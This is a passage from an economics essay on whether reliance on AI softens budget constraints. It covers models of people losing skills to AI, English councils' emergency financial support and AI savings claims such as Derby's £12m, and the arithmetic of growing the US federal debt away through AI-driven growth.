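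The result depends on strong assumptions: context-specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge, nobody is rewarded for adding to the shared stock of general knowledge, and, in the basic model, AI adds nothing to that stock. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since AI already helps scientists design proteins. In an extension where AI produces some general knowledge but cannot fully replace human effort, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge rather than zero. An elasticity above 4 is also very high, and the paper does not measure the elasticity. Compulsory training, such as the years a doctor must study, would make effort less responsive.

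Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that programmers became less active on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow as they turned to AI. This decline is far less than a collapse of knowledge. The model also contains no failures or rescues, but it suggests that an AI backstop could cause harm that a single institution would overlook. If a hospital's engineers stop investigating faults because AI repairs them, other hospitals lose whatever those engineers would have discovered.

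### When AI makes people learn more

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, study one person's self-control and find that AI can discourage or encourage learning. In their model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate payoff and a long one with a larger payoff later. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed, but she learns nothing while using it. Resisting an immediate payoff is unpleasant, and the unpleasantness rises with the square of the payoff she gives up.

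AI makes the immediate payoff more tempting. The researcher may hand the long project to AI and stay unskilled, or drop it for a quick project done with AI. She may even switch to a short project and do it herself, because having AI available makes it harder to wait. This last result fits the programming students who felt less motivated without using AI, but it does not hold if the difficulty of self-control rises in proportion to the payoff given up.

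An example with invented numbers shows how AI can have the opposite effect. An unskilled researcher succeeds 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, while a skilled one always succeeds. A successful short project is worth 1 and a successful long one is worth 4. Exercising self-control reduces the researcher's utility by 3.6 times the square of the immediate payoff she turns down.

| Researcher's situation | Best choice of project | Payoff per period |
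|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, no AI available | Long, done alone | 4 × 0.5 − 3.6 × 0.5² = 1.1 |
| Unskilled, using AI | Long, done with AI | 4 × 0.8 − 3.6 × 0.8² ≈ 0.9 |
| Skilled | Short, done alone | 1 |

Without AI, the researcher prefers to stay unskilled, which is worth 1.1 to her, because the temptation that comes with skill would outweigh its benefits. With AI, staying unskilled is worth only 0.9, so if she is patient enough, she acquires the skill and gets 1. She therefore learns more with AI but ends up worse off.

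This happens only when self-control costs fall within a certain range and long projects have very high returns, and nobody has tested it. A simpler explanation for the gains that Contractor and Reyes measured is that AI can teach. Fudenberg and Levine leave this out, since the researcher in their model either delegates the task or does it alone.

The two models call for different remedies. A researcher who knows she is easily tempted might welcome a rule that keeps AI away from beginners. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people gain from the advice they take, but the harm falls on those who come later, so they would have no reason of their own to want such a rule.

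### From people to institutions

Experimenters assign AI access at random, but institutions choose whether to use it, and those already in trouble may have the most reason to rely on it. A hospital that depends on AI could therefore perform badly even if AI had no effect on its staff's effort, just as subsidised firms in the former socialist countries could do badly because of problems that predated the subsidy. Institutions can also promote staff who use AI for hints, or keep a few specialists who regularly work without it, so when individuals lose skill, the institution need not lose as much.

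Competition may limit the damage. A clinic whose doctors miss too many growths could lose patients and also doctors, who care about the skills a job gives them. This protection is weaker if every clinic relies on the same AI. It hardly applies to a council, whose residents cannot easily switch to another.

Career concerns could make managers rely on AI more or less. A manager who expects to move on in three years has little reason to protect skills the institution will need in ten. But managers may avoid AI to look competent. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who were worried about their image followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew it was right 85% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

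Working with AI does not necessarily let people escape blame, either. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people across four studies to judge how responsible a bank employee was for a lending error, sometimes imagining themselves as the employee. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

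People seem to feel more responsible when they have a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone while an AI limited the actions they could take. After a crash, people felt less responsible if the AI had left them only one action, but it made no difference whether they had two, four or six. If managers react the same way, those who merely approve an AI's repairs will feel less responsible than those who can choose between them. Neither study measured whether feeling responsible made people work harder.

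Budgets are another difference, because an institution can decide how much skill to pay for. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI is better than some of its workers but sometimes fails. Keeping those workers involved lowers output now but preserves skills the firm may need later. The firm can keep them involved by requiring them to handle a minimum number of cases before they get AI, or to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

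A firm that bears the cost of an AI failure has a reason to pay for that reserve of skill. A hospital that expects the ministry to send AI agents whenever something breaks has much less reason to, and it could cut its training budget even if its doctors stayed just as motivated. Experiments on individuals cannot detect such a cut, which may affect an institution more than how hard each employee tries.

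## English councils that budget for savings from AI

English councils publish their budgets, which can show how far they rely on AI. A few now include savings they expect AI to produce. Councils are short of money, and the government has a scheme for those that cannot balance their books. A council could therefore count on AI savings partly because it expects help if the savings fall short.

### How a council fails

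An English council must balance its budget every year and cannot go bankrupt as a company can. Its finance officer issues a section 114 notice, under the Local Government Finance Act 1988, to warn that the council is about to spend unlawfully, usually because it expects to spend more than its income for the year. *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices*, from the think tank Institute for Government, explains that the council can then take on no new spending without the finance officer's permission, and that its leaders must meet within 21 days to discuss how to close the gap. The council must still provide the services the law requires, such as social care. Ministers can also send commissioners to run part or all of the council.

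Only Hackney and Hillingdon issued a notice in the 30 years before 2018. Eight councils then issued 12 between 2018 and 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2025* (2025). The government rarely gives a failing council money, because it does not want others to take risks in the hope of the same treatment. Since 2020 it has offered exceptional financial support (EFS) instead. Councils normally have to keep capital funds, which pay for buildings and equipment, separate from money for running costs. Under EFS, ministers let a council treat some running costs as capital costs, so it can pay them by selling assets or borrowing.

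The government originally intended Exceptional Financial Support (EFS) for councils struggling during the pandemic, then expanded it to stop the run of section 114 notices. The expansion worked, and no council issued a notice because of insolvency between Nottingham's notice in late 2023 and the tracker's publication.

### From five councils to 36

The table shows how EFS has grown. The figures for 2022–23 and 2026–27 come from the government's lists, *Exceptional Financial Support for local authorities for 2022-23* and *Exceptional Financial Support for local authorities for 2026-27*. The other two come from the Institute for Government and are in 2025–26 prices.

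| Financial year | Councils | Amount agreed for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 5 (one withdrew) | £0.13bn |
| 2024–25 | 27 | £1.6bn |
| 2025–26 | 28 | £1.3bn |
| 2026–27 | 36 | £1.5bn |

These totals are rough because the government also agrees support for years that have already ended. It has agreed about £0.6bn for 2023–24 for Woking, Birmingham and Thurrock alone. *Exceptional Financial Support increases* (Peters, 2026) reported £1.9bn for 37 authorities in the latest round, but that figure includes nearly £0.4bn for earlier years and a small sum for the City of London's housing account. Agreed sums can also fall later. In February 2026, Birmingham's support for the six years to 2025–26 fell from about £1.4bn to £1.0bn, and the city is not among the 36 councils with support for 2026–27.

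Most councils that receive Exceptional Financial Support (EFS) receive it again. Of the 28 councils in the original list for 2025–26, 21 are on the list for 2026–27. Slough relied on EFS for eight years in a row and now has agreement for a ninth.

### Soft, or hard but late

The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) argues that EFS is trapping some councils in a debt "doom spiral", and urges the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to find a sustainable alternative. In a hypothetical example, a council is short by £10m every year and borrows the money at 5% interest, repaying each loan in equal instalments over 20 years. The first loan adds £0.8m a year to its costs, so the next year it has to borrow £10.8m. After five years, the annual gap is £14.7m, although its services cost no more than before. Selling buildings would avoid the interest, but the council can sell each one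 only once.

The MJ, a magazine for council managers, wrote in 2024 that the scheme was "anything but" a government bailout, because councils must repay what they borrow. Kornai's definition of a rescue is wider, since the Hungarian firms he studied often survived on another loan from a state bank. A council has a soft budget constraint, despite the loan agreement, if it expects to meet the repayments by borrowing again, or expects the debt to be cancelled, instead of repaying out of its own income.

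Havering, in east London, forecasts that it will need £54m of exceptional financial support (EFS) in 2026–27, and its officers call a further request for 2027–28 "unavoidable". In November 2026 the council asked the government to cancel its outstanding emergency borrowing and the interest on it (Peters, 2026, *Havering leader calls for exceptional financial support debt to be written off*). If ministers agreed, they would turn a loan into a grant, and 35 other councils would have reason to ask for the same.

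Even if every council repays, the budget constraint can be soft for the councillors who decide to borrow, because residents pay later. Hillingdon, in west London, has agreement for £150m of exceptional financial support (EFS) over two years, and its loans will take 20 years to repay. By then most of the councillors who took the decision will have left office. According to Ruislip Residents, a local residents' association, the council's cabinet member for finance said in September 2025 that the support would have "no cash cost which falls upon local residents". Four months later, the council's finance director told councillors: "EFS is not free money. It needs to be repaid."

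EFS also costs the government very little up front, since the council supplies the money. That may have made ministers more willing to step in, and cheap AI repairs might do the same. Ministers were reluctant to hand out grants but agreed to loans for dozens of councils. The comparison with AI is an inference, and the number of applicants could have grown for other reasons.

The government attaches "rigorous conditions" to exceptional financial support (EFS), including a full assessment of the council's finances, according to its February 2026 announcement, *Councils to get exceptional financial support to balance books*. But it lists statutory interventions, in which it becomes directly involved in running a council, at only three of the 36. Most English councils with EFS keep their powers, so their leaders give up less in return for the rescue than the leaders of Italy's overspending regions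 did.

### Derby's £12 million

The largest published claim about AI savings comes from Derby, a city in the East Midlands. Its cabinet considered a £7m contract with the supplier ICS.AI, with running costs of up to £1m a year. Derby City Council's *Council embarks next phase of AI* put expected savings at £3.925m in 2024–25, rising to at least £12.25m a year once the programme was complete. AI assistants would answer residents' questions by phone and online, and AI would help social care staff review whether people living at home were getting the right level of care.

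Derby City Council's plan included a stopping rule. According to the cabinet report, the second phase would not start until the first had produced its results, and the third depended on both. Smaller stages reduce the amount already spent when a council decides whether to continue, although councillors could have changed the rule themselves.

Accounts of the results differ. The supplier's announcement, *ICS.AI client Derby City Council announces £7.5M AI savings* (2025), gave that figure as a running total in June 2025. *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs* (Slater, 2026) reports that the council's chief executive, Paul Simpson, told a scrutiny meeting in January 2026 that the plan to save £12m "has been delivered". A Derby City Council statement about two awards says only that the new way of working has "identified" £12m, which a council can do long before it spends any less. It is also unclear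 whether the £12m is a yearly saving, as in the original target, or a total since the programme began.

Simpson said AI had allowed the council to remove 100 vacant posts. Removing a vacant post always cuts the budget, but it cuts spending only if the council would otherwise have filled the post or paid agency staff to do the work. At an assumed £40,000 a year each, the 100 posts would account for £4m, or a third of the £12m. Much of the rest may come from what the supplier's *Derby City Council's AI Transformation Recognised on ITV* calls managing demand. That could mean AI answers questions that employees used to handle. In social care, it could also mean that residents get less care, which may be right in some cases but is not a gain in efficiency. Checking this would require records of what happened to people after the AI-assisted reviews.

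The council's accounts give the claim some support. Derby City Council's *Council reports greater progress on journey to financial stability* says the council met its whole savings target in 2025–26 and underspent by £4m. If that target included the AI savings, a complete failure to deliver them would have left a gap that was hard to hide. But changes to government funding helped, and the underspend is for the whole council, so it cannot show how much AI contributed. Even if the only real saving were the £4m from vacant posts, it would cover the AI's running costs four times over. The programme may well have been worth buying, although the evidence does not establish the full £12m.

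ICS.AI has offered other councils a guarantee of £5m in savings, and its chief executive said that AI could save £2.6bn if councils across the UK adopted it. That is more than all the EFS agreed for 2026–27, but the forecast comes from a company with a product to sell. The guarantee could be more useful than the forecast if it obliges the supplier to make up any shortfall, because it would then work like insurance and give the supplier a reason not to exaggerate.

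### Small savings and large gaps

Other councils expect much smaller savings. *Bury Council ponders using AI for budget gains* (Lepone, 2026) reports that Bury, in Greater Manchester, expected to save about £1m from changes involving AI, or about 6% of its £16m budget gap. Those changes also include cutting vacant manager posts and agency work. Walsall Council's *Detailed summary of operational savings 2026/27 to 2029/30* lists a saving of £150,000 from automating routine transactions, slightly less than the council expects from reorganising its human resources department. No final accounts can yet show whether Walsall made this saving, because the financial year ends in March 2027.

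None of these three councils with published AI savings appears on the government's EFS lists for 2022–23 or for 2024–25 to 2026–27, so they offer no direct evidence that expecting EFS makes a council count on AI.

Councils in worse trouble may also find AI savings harder to achieve. CIPFA, the professional body for public finance, reviewed Hillingdon after it applied for Exceptional Financial Support (EFS). The resulting *Hillingdon Council External Assurance Review* (2026) describes poor data, weak financial controls, problems with a new finance system and a poor record of delivering savings. To balance its 2026–27 budget, the council must deliver all of a planned £21.1m in savings, on top of receiving EFS. Poor data would hamper any AI system that depends on accurate records. EFS can also make AI savings harder to achieve, because a council that spends its capital on running costs has less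 left to invest in new systems.

A wider group of councils depends on "transformation", which means reorganising services, often with new technology. Westmorland and Furness, in north-west England, needs to save over £30m in 2026–27, and at least £5.75m of that is due to come from its transformation programme. Its officers said that a section 114 notice would be "inevitable" unless the council found £40m over three years (Eichler, 2026, *Council faces 'inevitable' bankruptcy without £40m savings*).

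York faces a gap of £32.3m over two years. According to its finance director's summary of a review, the council must deliver its savings and speed up transformation, or else consider EFS to avoid the risk of a section 114 notice (Eichler, 2026, *York council may seek government help over £32m budget gap*). The two councils have similar problems, but York's report names a rescue as the fallback, which is closer to a soft budget constraint. However, naming a legal option does not prove that the council has made less effort because of it.

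### Demand and funding

Many councils might have run out of money no matter how carefully they budgeted. According to the Institute for Government, the money available to councils per person fell by 28.8% in real terms between 2010–11 and 2019–20, and was still 22.2% below its 2010–11 level in 2024–25. By 2019–20, councils in the most deprived areas had lost a third of their spending power, compared with 14% in the least deprived. Central government also limits increases in council tax, the local property tax. A council that provides social care can raise it by at most 5% a year unless it wins a referendum or gets special permission.

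Councils cannot refuse care to people who are legally entitled to it. The average cost of looking after a child in care rose by 35% in real terms between 2015–16 and 2023–24, to £97,326 a year, according to the National Audit Office's *Local government financial sustainability summary* (2025). Social care's share of council spending rose from 53% in 2009–10 to 68.5% in 2024–25. *Social care is main driver of councils' emergency funding requests* (McGauran, 2026) reported that 60% of councils named social care as the main cause of EFS requests. Councils asking for help have a reason to blame demand, but the rise in costs is consistent with their explanation.

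But these pressures affect every council that provides social care, and most do not receive EFS, so local decisions must explain some of the difference. The Institute for Government says that every council that issued a section 114 notice had mismanaged its finances to some degree, but that funding cuts had pushed some of them towards risky investments.

The two explanations are hard to separate in Hillingdon's case. The council did not raise council tax between 2009–10 and 2018–19. CIPFA calculates that charging the outer London average would bring in another £26.6m a year, about three quarters of the overspend forecast for 2025–26. The low tax could reflect a council spending more than it raises in the hope of a rescue, but the freeze came before EFS existed, and for five of those years the government paid councils to freeze their tax. Reaching the average now would take a rise of about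 17%, more than the normal limit allows in a single year.

More recent decisions fit the soft-budget explanation better. CIPFA found that Hillingdon was not ambitious enough about closing its budget gap and had postponed reviews of several services until after the May 2026 elections. A council that feared a section 114 notice might have moved faster, but councillors facing an election might have delayed unpopular cuts even without Exceptional Financial Support (EFS).

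### What data would separate the explanations

Surveys show how many councils expect to seek a rescue, which is close to, but not the same as, how many expect to receive one. In the *Council budget setting survey 2026/27* by the LGA, the councils' national association, 34% of respondents had applied for Exceptional Financial Support or were likely to, rising to 47% among councils that provide social care. A finance chief who says the council will need support might still doubt that ministers will grant it. A better survey would have separate questions on how likely the council is to fail, how likely ministers are to help, and how likely they are to cancel the debt later. Researchers could then compare councils with similar care costs and funding to see whether those more confident of help had saved less beforehand.

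They could also test, as the Swedish studies did, whether councils with rescued neighbours run down their reserves faster, although a rise in care costs shared by neighbouring councils could produce the same pattern.

Changes to government funding offer another test. A minister told Parliament that only about a third of councils used to get funding that broadly matched their assessed needs, and that reforms will raise this to nine in ten by 2028–29 (Parallel Parliament, *Local Government Finance*). If underfunding is the main problem, councils that gain from the reforms should stop needing EFS, while those that lose should apply more often. If the councils that gain keep applying, expected rescue or poor management becomes a more likely explanation. The test would have to compare councils with similar debts, because old EFS loans will keep some of them in trouble even with better funding.

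Councils would need to publish the savings they budgeted for each AI project, how much their spending fell, and what happened to the service. If councils were honestly over-optimistic, their shortfalls should be similar whether or not they expected help. But if councils sure of EFS achieved 40% of their planned AI savings while similar councils with no hope of it achieved 70%, that would suggest that expecting rescue had made the first group careless about forecasts or slow to carry out the plans. A decision on Havering's debt would provide a known date for such a comparison, because other councils would have set some budgets before learning of it and some after.

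## The United States federal debt and expected growth from AI

English councils hope AI will cut their costs, while some members of the United States government hope it will help the economy grow fast enough to make the federal debt manageable. The government owes outside lenders about $32 trillion, roughly a year's national output (GDP). The more familiar figure of $40 trillion also includes money that one part of the government owes another.

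### What officials have said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the debt on CNBC in August 2026 that "we can grow our way out of that" (Pringle 2026, *Trump plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt crisis*). A month later, he told an audience at Southern Methodist University, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this" (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). President Trump said on 21 August that "the way you take care of debt is with growth". Vice President JD Vance described a plan to reach "a point where our economy is growing faster than our debt", according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance says Bessent has 'discreet' plan to address $40 trillion national debt* (2026).

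None of these remarks mentions AI. According to Richmond's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Says U.S. Can Achieve 3% GDP Growth* (2026), Bessent said in a separate discussion of inflation in June 2026 that AI productivity gains and energy exports could let the economy grow quickly without raising prices, as productivity gains had in the 1990s. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, was also discussing inflation when he called AI a "huge positive supply shock" in Axios' *Trump's economic adviser* (2025).

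A Financial Times column, reprinted in the Irish Times as *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), said the White House economic team believed that deregulation and an AI "productivity miracle" would bring debt down. Elon Musk, who ran the administration's cost-cutting drive in early 2025, later said that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (Pringle, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*).

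Phillip Swagel, director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, said publicly in October 2026 that AI would strengthen growth, but that growth alone would probably not stabilise the debt.

### How growth, interest and deficits move the ratio

Wolfers (2026), in *Can America Grow Its Way Out of Debt?*, builds the standard formula in three steps. The government adds to its debt when it spends more than it raises in taxes, even before it pays interest. This gap is the primary deficit, d. The government also owes interest on its existing debt, b, at a real rate (the rate after inflation) of r. Growth at a real rate of g makes the debt smaller relative to GDP. If b and d are shares of GDP, the yearly change in the debt ratio is

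Δb ≈ d + (r − g)b.

When debt equals GDP, b is 1, and the ratio stops rising once g reaches r + d.

The primary deficit is now about 3% of GDP. The government paid a little over $1 trillion in interest last year, or about 3.2% of its debt, which is a real rate of 1.2% if inflation is 2%. Suppose the economy would grow 2% a year without extra growth from AI. The table shows what would happen if AI added 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points to that rate.

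| Growth | Change in the ratio in the first year | Debt after ten years, primary deficit stays at 3% | Debt after ten years, half of spending lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +2.2 points | 121% of GDP | 121% of GDP |
| 2.5% | +1.7 points | 116% | 113% |
| 3.5% | +0.7 points | 106% | 99% |

The last column assumes that spending other than interest starts at 20% of GDP and that half of it does not rise with the extra growth, so the primary deficit shrinks. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth stops the debt-to-GDP ratio from rising only under these assumptions.

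The real interest rate is 1.2% in every row. If the rate on the whole debt rose as much as growth, r − g would not change. With a steady primary deficit, debt would then reach 121% of GDP in every row.

Different interest rates also help explain why estimates of the growth America needs range from 3% to 6%. At a real rate of 1.2%, the formula gives 4.2%. Wolfers's figure of 6% implies a real rate of 3%. Swagel, who warned that he was calculating on the spot, assumed a nominal interest rate of 4–5% and arrived at real growth of 5–6%. The higher rates are a better guide to new borrowing, because investors recently demanded over 5.3% to lend for 30 years. The government still pays less on average because it borrowed much of the money when rates were lower. As those loans mature, the growth it needs will rise from about 4% towards 6%, unless rates fall.

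A lower figure is possible if the primary deficit shrinks as the economy grows. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that growth of 3.5–4% over a decade is needed. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Can We "Grow Our Way" Out of Debt?*, show the ratio roughly stabilising at 3% growth, which partly supports Bessent's arithmetic. But they note that American growth has reached 3% in only five calendar years since 2000, and has averaged 1.8% so far in Trump's second term.

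### Why the estimates differ

Most economists who have modelled this find that AI would slow the rise in debt without stopping it. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) model an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth for three decades. Bales (2026) adds 0.4 points in *The silent wager*, a study for the German state development bank KfW. In February 2026, Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* published early estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from three economists, including Kevin Khang of the fund manager Vanguard.

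| Estimate | Year | Debt without an AI boom | Debt with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | 2056 | 175% of GDP | 136% of GDP |
| Bales, constant interest rates | 2056 | 185% | 139% |
| Bales, falling interest rates | 2056 | 185% | 113% |
| OECD, for its member countries together | 2036 | 150% | 140% |
| Khang, for the United States | Late 2030s | 180% | 120% |

Khang's 60-point gap, which looks like the most hopeful result, compares a boom with a crisis in which AI disappoints, growth slows and nervous investors push up borrowing costs, taking debt to 180% of GDP. His good outcome is about the same as the CBO's ordinary forecast of 120% of GDP in 2036, which assumes that AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

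Bales disagrees with Dynan and colleagues mainly about taxes and interest rates. Bales assumes that each 1% of extra GDP brings in 1.53% more revenue, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. In the scenario of Dynan and colleagues, GDP is 16% higher after 30 years. On Bales's assumption, and with revenue starting at about 17% of GDP, that would raise revenue by roughly 1.4% of GDP. Dynan and colleagues use a CBO estimate of 0.14% of GDP, a tenth as much. They also assume that interest rates rise with growth. Without that rise, their debt figure for 2056 would be another 12 points lower.

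Their result depends heavily on what Congress does. Of the 39 points by which AI lowers the debt, 30 come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, so only about 9 would remain if Congress kept all its spending in step with GDP. They call the improvement "partly illusory" if Congress returns spending to its usual share of GDP, as it has tended to do for defence and for most programmes outside pensions and health.

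### What an AI boom would take back

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a Brookings Institution working paper, looks at yearly deficits instead of the stock of debt. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit, including interest, from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036, but side effects specific to AI could offset more than half of the gain.

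Some federal benefits are tied to wages. Social Security, the state pension, bases a new retiree's benefit on average wages but afterwards raises it only with prices. If AI raised wages by 10%, later retirees would get pensions 10% higher, while those already retired would get nothing extra. Pension spending would therefore lag behind GDP at first, and each year's new retirees would narrow the gap. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton model, told Reuters that he expects a tiny effect on American debt within a decade. He adds that if doctors' private earnings rose, the government would have to pay them more to treat its patients. Bales, by contrast, treats health spending as depending on the number of retirees and hardly at all on GDP. AI could also increase that number. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that in one of the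 Brookings scenarios longer lives add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.

The rise in interest rates is harder to estimate. Companies borrow to build data centres, and households that expect to be richer save less, so lenders can charge more. Bove reports that Harris and colleagues put the extra interest at about $60 billion by 2036. On today's debt of $32 trillion, that would be a rate increase of less than 0.2 percentage points. If rates rose by as much as growth, the extra interest would be several times larger. The higher interest costs may also come before the benefits of faster growth. Long-term rates have reached their highest level in 24 years, and Ma lists heavy borrowing by AI companies among the causes.

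Income may also move from workers to the owners of capital, whom the government taxes at lower rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GDP is 100, that workers earn 60 and pay 25% in tax, and that owners earn 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 21. If AI raises GDP to 110 and the shares stay the same, it collects 23.1. If wages instead fall to 56 and owners get 54, it collects 22.1, which is about half the increase in revenue. A shift in income from poor to rich households, however, can raise revenue. Dynan and colleagues find that debt falls by 49 points instead of 39 if all the extra income goes to the top fifth of households, because those households pay higher average tax rates.

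People who lose their jobs pay less tax and may need support. In the Brookings paper's most disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people are working by 2036. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes Yale Budget Lab estimates in which debt levels off if productivity surges without mass unemployment. If many people lose their jobs and the government helps them, the budget still improves, but by less.

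According to Pringle's account of the Brookings paper, these offsets would cancel between half and two thirds of the gain. That would leave a deficit of roughly 4–5% of GDP. If debt equals GDP, real growth is 3% and inflation is 2%, a deficit of 5% of GDP keeps the debt ratio steady, because the debt and the economy both grow by 5%. An AI boom on this scale could therefore stop the debt ratio from rising without balancing the budget, as long as the growth lasted.

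### The case for optimism

Forecasters may be underestimating AI's effect on growth. METR found that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months, while the CBO's forecast attributes a tenth of a percentage point of growth to AI. Swagel says the CBO will incorporate its views on AI in its next forecasts, due early in 2027. AI may already be raising productivity. Bales reports that American productivity grew by 2.3% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, compared with about 1.4% a year before generative AI, though he says ordinary cyclical forces could explain the difference.

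Capable machines do not raise output until organisations change how they work. Personal computers were in use for more than 20 years before American productivity clearly accelerated, and factories took 30 to 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. AI could spread faster because offices already run on computers, but even a ten-year delay would matter to a government whose debt-to-GDP ratio is rising by about 2 percentage points a year.

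In *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, Wolfers (2026) reports that some technologists expect growth of 10% a year, while economists excited about AI expect growth to rise from 2% to 3%. He accepts that the technologists could be right, although he would bet against average growth of 6% over the next decade. With growth of 10% and a real interest rate of 3%, the debt ratio would fall by about 4 points in the first year. But if the boom pushed the real rate on the whole debt up to 7%, the ratio would only hold steady.

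Some optimists expect interest rates to fall instead, since a government with better prospects is a safer borrower. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026) quotes an estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower rates on government debt by 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. Bales assumes a drop of 0.3 points in his falling-rate scenario and calls even that highly optimistic. Long-term rates have risen during the AI boom, but oil prices and inflation have also pushed them up, so the rise does not show whether expected AI growth raises or lowers rates.

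The economist Dean Baker argues that the debt is not worth worrying about whether AI succeeds or fails. In *France’s Debt Problem is an AI Problem*, Baker (2026) says that demand for AI investment is the main cause of higher interest rates around the world. In his view, an AI boom would bring enough growth to make the debt manageable, while the collapse of an AI bubble would end the investment that has been driving rates up. In an earlier essay, *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026), he puts that investment at about 1.6% of American GDP.

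Baker's argument works best at the extremes. AI could justify continued investment, and so keep interest rates high, while adding only half a percentage point to growth, in which case debt in the worked example would still rise. A crash would also reduce tax revenue and raise spending on the unemployed, so lower interest rates would help the budget only if they saved more than the recession cost. A one-point fall in the rate on the whole debt would save about 1% of GDP a year, but the saving would come only gradually, as the government replaced old loans.

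### Has the hope changed policy?

No known study shows that expected AI growth has changed policy, which would require evidence that officials would otherwise have raised taxes or cut spending. Riedl (2026) warns Congress against hoping that AI will fix the deficit in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, but the warning is not evidence that members of Congress hope for this.

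While the Senate was considering the 2025 tax cuts, the White House's economists forecast that debt would fall to 94% of GDP over the next decade. The CBO estimated 117%, even after allowing for the bill's effect on growth, according to Axios' *White House economists project falling deficits from Trump agenda* (2025). The White House credited the projected improvement to the president's own policies, including the tax cuts, deregulation and tariffs. An optimistic growth forecast may have helped the bill, but that is different from expecting growth from AI.

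The proposed Trump Dividend is closer to spending a windfall. In September 2026 Trump promised every adult citizen $5,000 if Republicans won both houses of Congress. The White House's *Trump Dividend* (2026) says the strength of the economy makes the payment possible. Steil and Schuster put the cost at $1.3 trillion, about 4% of GDP. But Trump cited prosperity he said the country already had, and politicians often promise voters money shortly before an election.

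There is also evidence that expectations of AI growth merely coincide with the government's failure to reduce deficits. Trump had earlier proposed paying down the debt with tariffs, and later by selling visas to rich immigrants for $5 million each. A government that keeps proposing painless solutions would probably have put off raising taxes or cutting benefits even without AI. Voters dislike both, and Congress was running large deficits long before anyone expected AI to cover them.

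Politicians can give away an expected windfall before it arrives, as they did in 2001. The CBO was then projecting surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion, after several years of growth driven partly by computers and the internet. Congress cut taxes, and the surpluses disappeared within a few years, though a recession and two wars also contributed. The projection gave politicians a reason to cut taxes, which vaguer hopes for AI may not.

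The CBO's next forecast will offer a better test if it adds growth from AI and lowers its projected deficits. Researchers can then check whether Congress becomes less willing to offset new tax cuts or spending with savings elsewhere. They could compare this with what Congress did after earlier forecast improvements unrelated to AI.

If the expected growth from AI doesn't arrive, the harm from having waited for it again depends on interest rates. In the worked example without extra growth, Congress would have to cut the primary deficit by 2.2% of GDP today to hold the debt-to-GDP ratio steady. If it waited ten years, the required cut would be 2.0%, although debt would have risen to 121% of GDP. With a real interest rate of 3%, the required cut would grow from 4.0% to 4.4%, and debt would reach 142%. Waiting does little harm while the government's average interest rate is below the growth rate,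 but the larger debt would make any later rise in rates more expensive.

### Rules about forecasts

If the government counts on growth from AI to ease its debt, there is no rescuer who could commit in advance to refusing a bailout. A budget rule can instead limit which forecasts politicians may use. Chile has such a rule for copper, its main export. Independent experts estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's trend growth, and the government bases its spending on the revenue it would collect at those levels. A high copper price does not by itself let ministers spend more. A similar rule for AI could let Congress count only the growth in an independent forecast, and spend any revenue beyond that only after it had arrived.

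The independent forecaster might be too cautious, as the CBO may have been. For a few years, taxes would then be higher, or services poorer, than necessary. Congress could correct that mistake by cutting taxes or spending more, which is politically much easier than raising taxes or cutting spending after an optimistic forecast has failed.

American rules are weaker than this. The CBO is independent, but Congress can choose how to use the CBO's figures. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured the tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. A legislature can drop a forecasting rule, just as Hungary's could drop its bankruptcy trigger.

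If the growth does not come, the one possible rescuer is the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. It could hold interest rates down to make the debt cheaper, and people who had lent to the government would lose part of their money to inflation. Kevin Warsh, its chair since May 2026, has argued that productivity gains from AI allow lower rates without higher inflation. Bales warns that cutting rates in anticipation of gains that never arrive would be a costly mistake, and inflation was already 4.2% in May. A Treasury that expected this help would have a soft budget constraint in the strict sense, and the central bank's independence would be the commitment device against such a rescue. In October, however, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, which suggests they did not think a rescue was close.

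## Cyber attacks, state guarantees and AI that repairs other people's software

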